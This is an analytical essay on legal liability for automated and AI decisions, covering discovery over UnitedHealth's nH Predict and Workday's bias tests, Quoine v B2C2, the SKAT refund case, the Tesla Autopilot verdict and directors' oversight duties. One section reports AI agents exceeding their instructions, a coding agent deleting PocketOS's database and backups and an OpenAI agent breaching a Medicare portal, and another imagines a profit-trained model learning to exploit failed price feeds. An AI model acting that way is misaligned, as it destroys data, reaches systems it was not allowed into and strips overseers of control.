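She could not tell from any of this whether the score puts older applicants at a disadvantage. She would need the results of many other people to find out. Derek Mobley's lawyers have been trying to get such results for their case against Workday.

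### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

In discovery, American plaintiffs can demand only documents that are relevant to a claim still in the case. In *Lokken*, the remaining claims are about whether UnitedHealth broke its promise that clinicians would make decisions, so the most relevant evidence is about human review.

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked to split discovery into two stages. It would first produce evidence only on whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the eight named plaintiffs' cases, and then ask for summary judgment. The plaintiffs would get evidence about other members only if they defeated that motion. Courts sometimes allow this when a narrow question could end a case cheaply.

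In *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused on 8 September to split discovery and summary judgment into two stages. She reasoned that the plan would save money only if UnitedHealth won at the first stage. Otherwise the plaintiffs would have to go through both steps twice. She also expected the two sides to keep arguing about which stage a document belonged to, because much of the evidence concerned both the eight plaintiffs and everyone else.

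Her decision matters because a doctor may have a plausible reason for ending one patient's cover on the day nH Predict estimated, but such explanations would be much less convincing if the same thing happened to 280 out of 300 patients.

UnitedHealth continued to withhold documents, and the plaintiffs asked the court to order their release. Elkins ruled on seven groups of requests on 9 March 2026, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026):

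| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims policies | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017; documents discussing nH Predict | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals; documents on compliance with general medical standards |
| Development of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
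| Finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle claims for care after a hospital stay, and the projected savings | General figures on value, revenue and profit |
| Investigations | Government investigations into its use of AI for these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
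| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the members' names | Nothing the plaintiffs asked for |
| Staff involved | Contact details of those who helped decide to end cover for 300 members; names of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | Details for the rest of the proposed class |

Elkins let UnitedHealth withhold the source code because she did not think it was relevant to the claim that the company had broken a promise. That seems right. The code might show how nH Predict arrived at an estimate of 17 days, but not whether a doctor felt free to allow 25. Training materials, performance targets and disciplinary records could show that. The plaintiffs would have had a stronger case for seeing the code if the court had not dismissed their claim that it was unreasonable to use the program at all.

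UnitedHealth objected to naming the developers, arguing that the request rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Elkins replied that the parties could argue that point later. If a defendant could withhold evidence just by denying the allegation, plaintiffs would rarely get any.

She also rejected the argument that records from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth started using the program, were irrelevant. The plaintiffs need those records to see what changed.

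UnitedHealth did better where it had evidence. A sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict in rehabilitation or long-term hospitals was enough to exclude those facilities, because the plaintiffs had nothing to contradict it. It also said that thousands of employees had been involved in ending members' cover, so Elkins limited that request to 300 members. She did not specify how to choose them. A random sample would let the plaintiffs estimate how often something happened across the whole class to within about six percentage points, and it would be much harder to attack than a sample chosen by either side.

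UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply, a deadline the US District Court for the District of Minnesota later extended in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). The documents will not be public, as ArentFox Schiff points out, so other patients will learn only what comes out in court filings or at trial.

### Workday's private bias tests

Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and Mobley's lawyers wanted the data, the testing code and the results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused their request on 29 May 2026. She held that all three were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between clients and lawyers for legal advice confidential.

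The plaintiffs relied on *Upjohn*, a Supreme Court decision under which privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. They argued that data scientists' work does not become privileged just because a lawyer supervises it. Beeler agreed with the general rule, but Workday's lawyers had gone beyond supervising by selecting the data themselves. She thought disclosing the data could reveal the lawyers' thinking, according to Favro in *AI Governance*. Workday had also restricted access to people who needed the tests for legal advice, and had not submitted the data to a regulator. Judge Lin upheld the ruling on 24 June, calling it "well-reasoned", according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

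This reasoning is more convincing for the choice of data than for the results. If a test found that applicants over forty get a "low" score twice as often as younger ones, that would be a fact about the product and would reveal little about the lawyers' thinking. The best answer to this objection is that the ruling protects only Workday's test, so the plaintiffs can still try to establish the fact with a test of their own.

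The ruling could encourage or discourage useful testing. A supplier that expects its tests to be used as evidence against it may decide not to run any, so privilege makes it safer to look for problems. But engineers need to know what is wrong with a biased tool to fix it, and the more widely the supplier shares its results with them, the harder it is to argue that the tests were only for legal advice.

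Privilege also limits how a supplier can use its own test results. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed because Workday had disclosed only that the tests existed. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company citing favourable results in its defence may have to disclose the data behind them.

The firm advises companies to keep privileged tests separate from those they run for regulators. A supplier could then test a tool privately, fix the worst problems and run a public test only when it expects to pass. Applicants would benefit from the fixes, but the published result would be little evidence of how the tool had treated earlier applicants. Laws that require bias audits would make it harder to keep tests privileged, because a company can't easily claim that it ran a legally required test only to get a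 lawyer's advice.

To run their own test, the plaintiffs need applicant data. Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data, because a company only has to produce what it controls. Workday's contract gives customers "all right, title and interest" in their content (CDF Labor Law, 2026), and they can go to court to stop Workday from disclosing it. The plaintiffs can demand the data from the employers instead, as Workday itself suggested, according to Seyfarth. But some employers have already told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work this out. A few large employers could supply enough data for a good test, although Workday might then argue that their settings were unusual.

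The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's own workforce reports and its documents on compliance with the rules for federal contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so these records may show whether it knew about possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for applicant data because the standard workforce report counts employees by sex, race and type of job, and omits their ages and all rejected applicants.

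### The ten-euro phone contract

In the EU, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR without suing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what that explanation must contain.

A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision before a court in Vienna.

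The Vienna court's expert thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated the same way, so she could check the result. On 27 February 2025 the EU Court held instead that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. She must be able to tell which of her data it used. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself, because the explanation is meant to let her contest the decision.

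For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. The agency could tell CK, for example, that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. It cannot refuse to explain just because its calculations are complicated. It must also explain why the score it sent her differed from the assessment that led to her being refused the contract.

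Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that wants to keep information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's in each case. The Court also held that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied people access when that would reveal a trade secret.

A short explanation is hard to check. Marta's bank could tell her in good faith that it counts missed payments from the past two years, and she would still find that hard to verify. CK seems to have received a wrong explanation, and she noticed only because it contradicted the refusal. A regulator or judge can inspect the secret material, but only if someone gives them a reason to look.

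### Teachers who could not check their scores

Teachers in Houston had a similar problem with more at stake. Between 2011 and 2015, their school district rated them partly with software from the company SAS, which compared their students' progress on tests with the state average. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The district never verified the scores, and SAS would not show the code to the district or the teachers.

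The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) for the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith noted that a public school must tell a teacher why it wants to dismiss her in enough detail for her to show any error. The district had given teachers a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, but nobody could recalculate a score from that. The union's expert could not recalculate the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

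Each score also depended on data about other teachers' students, so a teacher could not verify hers even with complete records for her own classes. The district had told teachers that it would not recalculate one teacher's score on its own, because it would have to pay for the whole analysis again and everyone else's score might change.

Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers dismissed for drug use after their urine samples were destroyed. The appeals court in that case held that a description of the laboratory's methods could not replace a chance to retest the samples. The Houston district argued that its scores were only one factor in a dismissal. Smith replied that, given the district's official targets, it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would feel free to ignore them.

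He did not order SAS to reveal its code. If a public body's secret algorithm denies people due process, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". A school district therefore has good reason to negotiate for access before it buys such software. Otherwise, it may not be able to use the scores to dismiss anyone.

Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. The constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so an inaccurate score may be lawful even if a score that nobody can check is not. On the one remaining claim, he refused to give the district summary judgment but did not finally decide for the teachers. The district settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). It had stopped using the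 software the year before. The ruling would not help a teacher at a private school, because due process applies only to public bodies.

### Spain opens the code

Spain's Supreme Court went further and ordered the government to disclose the code itself. The case concerned BOSCO, a government program that electricity companies use to check whether applicants meet the legal conditions for a discount on their bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, first asked for the code in 2018 (Civio, 2025). It received the technical specification and test cases, but two courts agreed with the government that the code should stay secret. They accepted that the code was the government's intellectual property and that attackers could use it to reach databases with information about disability and gender violence.

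The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) overturned those rulings on 11 September 2025. The judges held that a description of what BOSCO does was not enough, because people also had to be able to check its instructions against the law. A program that misapplies a condition will repeat the error for everyone in the same position. Rejected applicants were unlikely to notice such an error because they did not learn the specific reason for their rejection. Civio said it had already found errors, including refusals to widows.

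The judges thought the government had not described the security risks precisely enough, and added that disclosure can also make software safer. They held that public bodies may sometimes need to publish their code, and that the public interest was stronger in this case. They did not hold that public bodies must always do so.

The ruling would not help Marta, because it rests on a law about access to public information and her bank is a private company. The judges also noted that the GDPR's duty to explain a decision differs from a duty to disclose code, although it does not rule out disclosure. But her case shows why Civio wanted more than the specification, since the bank's written policy correctly stated the two-year limit and only the code contained the mistake.

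BOSCO is well suited to this kind of check because it applies fixed legal conditions. But a widow it turns down would also need to see the data it used about her, since a program with no errors can still refuse her if her recorded income is out of date.

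## Fault when no person made the choice

Even a complete record of how software reached a result may not show that anybody was at fault. Some claims do not require fault. Disparate impact requires no intent, and a company can break a contract without knowing it. But liability for exploiting someone else's mistake usually requires knowing about it, deceit requires a lie that influenced the victim, and negligence requires carelessness. Courts look for fault in the people who designed the software, set it up or kept it running, often long before the harm, rather than in the software itself.

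### Ten bitcoins for one ether

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether a trading company could keep the profit from 13 trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed those offers. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and the number of offers on Quoine's exchange fell. The exchange's software then wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it, and automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best available price.

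B2C2, the trading company, also used software, which its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoins per ether when it found too few other offers to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins. On 19 April the program sold the two customers about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoins, for about 3,092 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although filled orders were irreversible under its terms, and B2C2 sued.

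Quoine argued that the buyers' mistake made the contracts invalid. In Singapore, one side's mistake about a fundamental term voids a contract if the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside on grounds of fairness if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until after they happened.

Four of the five judges therefore asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They considered anything he learned up to when the contract was made. If he had heard about Quoine's fault that afternoon and left the program running to profit from it, B2C2 could have lost.

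The evidence did not show that. The trial judge had accepted that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but by then the contracts already existed. The majority also thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

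Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew that night's market conditions would have thought. In his view, any trader would have seen a serious malfunction, as Boonen did the next morning. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. He would have reversed the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would leave B2C2 or anyone else worse off than before the trades.

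The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human trader taking a last look, because both sides had chosen to trade without one. That is fair for professional traders, but the majority's test gives programmers a reason not to think too hard about when an extreme price would apply. Boonen won partly because he had never considered in any detail how someone might come to accept his extreme price. The "should have known" part of the test limits this problem, although it did not help Quoine.

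### A trading program that learns

The majority confined its reasoning to "deterministic" programs, which it described both as always giving the same output for the same input and as unable to develop their own responses. Both descriptions fitted B2C2's software, and it made sense to ask what Boonen was thinking because he had picked the number 10 himself. A modern AI model can fit the first description but not the second. If its developers stop training it and switch off any randomness, it will give the same answer to the same input every time, but no programmer chose that answer.

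Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a model on past trades and rewarded it for profit. The model learns to offer ether at extremely high prices whenever another company's price feed fails, because buyers with no other seller sometimes pay them. If its programmer never thought about price feeds, under the majority's test he probably knew nothing relevant when he built the model, even though it exploits mistakes far more systematically than Boonen's program did.

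The buyers would have a stronger argument based on what happened later. If B2C2's staff reviewed the profits every week and saw where they came from, leaving the model running would be much like the conduct that the majority said should count. A company that never reviewed its profits would be harder to find at fault, unless a court decided that a reasonable company would have checked.

Mance's test works better for such a model, because it depends only on whether the error would have been obvious to someone who knew the circumstances, not on how the software arrived at the price. It is less suitable outside the law of mistake. A court can reverse a trade without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, but it should not find a person guilty of fraud because of something he would have known if he had been watching.

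### Exploiting a payment process

In an English case, the automatic process belonged to the alleged victim. Denmark deducts tax from company dividends, and some foreign shareholders can claim it back. Between 2012 and 2015 the Danish tax authority, SKAT, paid about 12.1 billion kroner (£1.4 billion) on 4,170 claims connected with share deals that traders had timed around dividend dates. None of the claims was valid under Danish tax law. SKAT sued dozens of people and companies in London, alleging that they had deceived it.

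Mr Justice Andrew Baker accepted that a person can commit deceit by lying to a machine in *Skatteforvaltningen Danish Customs and Tax Administration v Solo Capital Partners*, which he decided in the Commercial Court on 2 October 2025. Suppose an online form rejects everyone who leaves a certain box unticked, and an applicant ticks it falsely. The lie leads to the acceptance even though nobody reads the form, because its designers relied in advance on what a tick would mean. Baker called this "systemic reliance". In the Australian case on Joseph Pintarich's tax letter, by contrast, the judges held that a decision requires a mental process.

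Baker drew on *Renault v Fleetpro*, an English case from 2007. According to Out-Law, a law firm's news service, a car dealer obtained discounts for members of the public by putting a qualifying group's code on their orders. A Renault assistant typed the orders into a computer, which recorded them as part of the discount scheme. Renault claimed losses of almost £700,000.

SKAT's process was less automatic than Renault's. One clerk, Sven Nielsen, handled well over 90% of the claims, up to 80 a day. At 80 claims in an eight-hour day, he had six minutes for each, five times as long as the invented insurer's employee spends on a refusal. But his job was only to check that the right documents were there and the figures matched. Nobody had taught him what it meant to own a share for tax purposes. Baker found that he had not relied on any statement the documents might have contained about who was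 entitled to a refund.

SKAT therefore had to show that the people who designed the process had relied on such statements. It called no witness who could explain the design, and its own records suggested that they had not. While examining a claim in 2006 and 2007, officials had realised that the usual documents did not show whether a claimant was entitled to the money. SKAT later simplified the form. In 2012 an official wrote of unjustified refunds, "I dare not quantify our losses". SKAT was still paying refunds in 2015, by which time the disputed refunds on Carlsberg's dividend equalled 75% of all the tax due on it.

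Baker concluded that SKAT would have paid whether or not the claimants were entitled to refunds, so the alleged false statements could not have caused the payments. He also found that most of those statements did not appear in the documents. By analogy, someone who puts a fake coin in a vending machine deceives its owner, because the owner designed it to release a drink only for money. But someone who discovers that the machine releases a drink whenever he presses the button exploits it without deceiving anybody, even if he knows he ought to pay.

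A poorly guarded automated system can still be deceived if its designers made payment depend on a particular statement and that statement was false. The Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen Danish Customs Tax Administration v Solo Capital Partners Press Summary* (2025) says that fraudsters cannot defend themselves by arguing that the victim should have noticed. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, therefore goes too far when it warns that the inadequacy of an automated system "will be fatal" to this kind of claim.

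Dechert's warning to companies that cannot explain how their AI systems work is more convincing. An insurer that uses a model to read paperwork and pay claims may not know which statements affected the decision to pay. It could run a false claim through the model again with the lie removed. If the model still paid, the lie probably made no difference. If it refused, that would be good evidence that the lie had affected the decision, but the insurer would still want the model's designers to explain why they had asked for that information.

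According to Dechert, SKAT received permission to appeal the ruling in January 2026, and the Court of Appeal will hear the case in March 2027. In other proceedings, a New York jury awarded SKAT $500 million against several parties involved in some of the same activities, and Danish courts have convicted several of the London defendants.

### What counts as careless

Most accidents involving AI will probably lead to negligence claims, because these require neither knowledge nor intent. The claimant normally has to prove four things, as well as an actual loss:

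- **Duty:** the defendant had to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in the claimant's position.
- **Breach:** it was less careful than a reasonable person would have been.
- **Causation:** its carelessness helped to bring about the harm.
- **Foreseeability:** a careful person could have anticipated this kind of harm.

In Colorado Lawyer, Rick Wagner applies these tests to his hypothetical health insurer. The insurer delays paying for treatment because its software flagged a legitimate claim, and the patient gets worse. No employee meant to deny care, but a court could find the insurer careless for pressuring staff to follow the flags. The court would then ask whether relying on the software was a substantial factor in the patient's decline. The insurer did not have to foresee exactly how the harm would happen, only that such delays could injure somebody.

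A defendant may argue that the software's unexpected behaviour broke the chain of causation. Wagner explains that under Colorado law, this defence works only if the intervening event was unforeseeable and fully independent of the defendant. He doubts that it will often succeed, because he treats an organisation's software as part of its own conduct. In California, AB 316 rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

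Surprising behaviour by an AI system may even hurt the defendant. Monroy suggests in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may regard it as foreseeable and as evidence of weak safeguards. That would be unfair to a company with good safeguards, so it would need records of what it had tested and which risks it had considered before the accident.

### Tesla and the dropped phone

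On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

The lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to trial in federal court in Miami as a product liability case. This kind of claim focuses on what was wrong with a product or its warnings, but the jury still had to compare the parties' responsibility. In August 2025 it found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These figures are Tesla's share of total losses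 of about $129 million:

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tesla's 33% of about $129 million | about $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla only | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | about $242.6 million |

More than four-fifths of the total is therefore punishment. If the jury had awarded only compensation, Tesla would owe less than $43 million.

McGee was supposed to supervise the car, much as an employee is supposed to check an AI recommendation. The jury considered his failure the main cause of the crash but did not excuse the company that made the system. A supplier that expects people to stop paying attention may have to design its system to account for that.

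Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict later that month, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as still pending there. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) challenges only the $200 million in punitive damages, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury mainly blamed the driver.

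The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million, which would bring the total down to roughly $170 million. If it counts the full $129 million in compensation, the limit would be $387 million, and the existing punitive award would already be within it.

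### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In 2026 two AI agents did things that their users had apparently not asked for. In April a coding agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September and that the prime minister described its direct effects as minor. As of early December, neither incident appears to have led to a lawsuit, so no court has ruled on who was at fault.

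Knowledge would be hard to prove in either case. If nobody at a company knew what its agent was doing, *Quoine* suggests looking at what its staff knew when they set it up and while it was running. A warning from an earlier test would matter a great deal. As with Boonen's email, anything they learned afterwards would not show what they knew at the time. Later knowledge could still matter if they delayed telling the victims or let the agent continue.

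Deceit fits even less well, because software that uses a real password or access token it should not have used may exploit a weak control without making any false statement. A hacking law might apply, but the American hacking law requires that a person intended the access.

Negligence is a more promising claim for anyone who lost money through the PocketOS deletion. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, though techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database* (2026) reports that the data was eventually recovered. The recovery would reduce the damages, but the rental businesses could still have lost bookings during the outage.

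A rental business could argue that PocketOS should have kept the agent away from customer data and stored a backup somewhere the agent could not reach. PocketOS could blame its suppliers, and its founder says the incident exposed serious security flaws at the cloud platform Railway, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Any of these companies could still be at fault even though the agent broke its safety rules. Written instructions do not reliably control an AI agent, so a careful company would probably also have set technical limits on what the agent could delete.

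Colorado reduces a claimant's damages by its own share of fault, and awards nothing if that share is at least as large as the defendants' combined share. In a hypothetical suit under this rule by PocketOS against its suppliers over a $1 million loss, PocketOS would recover $600,000 if the jury found it 40% at fault, and nothing if the jury found it 50% at fault. Benavides and Angulo's damages were not reduced for any fault of their own, because the jury put all the fault on Tesla and the driver.

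PocketOS might also struggle because its loss was purely financial, and its contracts with suppliers may limit what it can claim. An Australian court could find that OpenAI had been careless but still award nothing in negligence to patients affected by the Medicare breach if they suffered no recognised harm. They might have a claim under privacy law instead.

### Should a careful company still pay?

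Negligence law does not hold a company liable if it took reasonable care and its AI agent caused harm anyway. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. The alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

A made-up company shows what would change. Its agent maintains other businesses' databases and earns the company $600,000 a year before safety costs and damages. Each accident costs a client $200,000. The company can choose between three levels of safety:

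| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Accidents a year | Clients' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 | $2,000,000 |
| Confirmation before every deletion | $300,000 | 2 | $400,000 |
| A person checks every job | $1,000,000 | 0 | $0 |

A reasonable company would require confirmation, which costs $300,000 and prevents $1.6 million of losses. It probably would not have to check every job, because that would cost another $700,000 and prevent only $400,000 more in losses. Under negligence, the clients who suffer the two remaining accidents would therefore receive nothing. Under strict liability, the company would pay them, but it would still choose confirmation because that is its cheapest option, at $700,000 including damages.

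The rules differ more in whether the company profits from running the agent. Under negligence, it makes $300,000 a year from the agent, even though the safeguard and the accidents together cost $100,000 more than the agent earns. Under strict liability, the company would lose that $100,000 and would have to improve the agent, raise its prices or stop using it. This is probably the best argument for strict liability, since courts in negligence cases normally consider how carefully a company used its agent and rarely whether it should have used it so much.

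Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove what a careful company would have done. The company holds much of the evidence for that, and the standard keeps changing. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that what passes for reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards settle.

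The same example can support negligence. Suppose the agent also saves clients $500,000 a year that the company cannot charge them for. Shutting it down would then do more harm than good, but strict liability would still give the company a reason to do so. Deciding in advance who should be strictly liable is also hard. The PocketOS deletion involved PocketOS, the maker of the coding agent, the developer of the underlying model and the cloud platform. Negligence lets a court compare what each did, whereas a strict rule would have to pick one of them or make them all liable and leave them to argue about their shares.

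Legislators have mostly avoided strict liability for everything an AI agent does. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closest, but a victim must still show that the software was defective. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires developers and deployers of certain high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. When Wagner wrote in spring 2026, the Act's duties were due to begin on 30 June after an earlier delay.

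Florida's Senate Bill 1616, by contrast, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driver-assistance systems, 凤凰网 reports. It stalled in committee in March 2026 but could return in a later session. Florida's attorney general wants the Tesla verdict overturned, partly because large punitive awards could discourage useful innovation, but his office is also suing OpenAI on a product liability theory, according to PYMNTS.

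The case for strict liability seems strongest when the victims never chose to deal with the company. Patients whose data is in a government portal cannot negotiate with an AI developer or check its safeguards, and they may gain nothing from its agent. PocketOS and its suppliers could have agreed in advance who would pay if an agent deleted data, so negligence and contract law may be enough for them.

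## Duties of directors, lawyers and judges to supervise

Under negligence or strict liability, the company usually pays for the harm, not the people who approved its software or signed its output. But some of those people have duties of their own. Directors owe their company a duty to supervise it, and lawyers owe the courts a duty to check what they file. Judges must decide their cases themselves, although the losing side generally cannot sue a judge who fails to.

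### What directors have to watch

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. One of these is the duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors to refer patients. Directors can breach it by making no real effort to have legal problems reported to the board, or by consciously ignoring warnings they receive.

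According to the law firm Akin Gump, a shareholder must show bad faith in both situations because the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that oversight is part of a director's duty of loyalty. Directors who honestly try to supervise but do it badly have not acted in bad faith. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. According to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), Chancellor Allen, who decided *Caremark*, called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

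Procedural rules make it even harder to hold directors liable for failing to supervise. A shareholder brings these derivative suits on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile, for example because most of the directors would probably be liable themselves.

Shareholders sometimes get past these obstacles. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sued after its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Blue Bell had safety manuals, and inspectors visited its plants, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not supervision by the board. It let the case proceed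 because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company day to day. McDonald's shareholders alleged that its head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must watch for problems and report them, mainly within their own area of responsibility, and that, like directors, they are liable only if they act in bad faith. Weeks later it dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings.

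Trials of directors for failing to supervise are very rare. Yehonatan Shiman writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that an $8 billion claim against Meta's leaders was perhaps the first such claim against a public company's director to reach trial, in July 2025. The defendants settled on the second day. A trial of current and former Blue Bell directors ended in March 2026. Their testimony about how the board monitored warnings "raised the court's eyebrows", according to *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) in Bloomberg Law, but Bloomberg Law still expected the directors to win.

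### A board that never asked for the error rate

In the invented example of the insurer, an employee approves 400 refusals a day. Suppose the directors approved the claims system after a presentation about savings and never asked how often the system was wrong. Over 250 working days, the employee approves 100,000 refusals. A regulator later finds that 20,000 of them were unlawful and fines the insurer $30 million. A shareholder sues to make the directors repay the fine.

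The shareholder would have to argue that the board had no reporting system. If the minutes show that a compliance officer reported every quarter on complaints and lawsuits, the board had a system, and the reports merely left out an important number. The directors were foolish not to ask for it, but they may have trusted the managers or assumed that a doctor read the files, and neither would be bad faith. Paying claims lawfully is as central to an insurer as food safety is to an ice cream maker, so the shareholder's case would be much stronger if the directors had never received any information about claims handling.

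Suppose the board does receive an audit report each quarter. Over a year, the share of wrong refusals in the auditors' sample rises from 12% to 24%. In the last two reports, the auditors add that state law requires a clinician to make these decisions and that the employee is not a clinician. The directors note each report and move to the next agenda item.

This claim is stronger because the reports are direct evidence of what the directors knew. Directors may have many innocent reasons for not asking a question, but far fewer for reading four reports of worsening results and doing nothing. The warning about state law matters more than the error rate because directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, even if doing so is profitable. A high error rate might be only a business problem, and Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable for taking business risks.

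The claim would probably fail if the board had responded, even without much success. After two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, Boeing's board created a safety committee and heard about safety risks from management at every meeting, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug still came off a Boeing jet in mid-air. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit in August 2026. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that such a claim requires a warning that clearly signals illegality or coming damage to the company and relates closely to the harm that follows, and that the directors must consciously ignore it. The insurer's directors would probably avoid liability if they had hired ten nurses, even if the error rate had fallen only from 24% to 21%.

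Commissioning audits can therefore expose a board to more legal risk than avoiding them, but only if the board ignores the results. Avoiding audits does not protect the insurer's officers. The head of claims probably sees the error rates whether or not the board asks, and under the McDonald's ruling she may have to report them.

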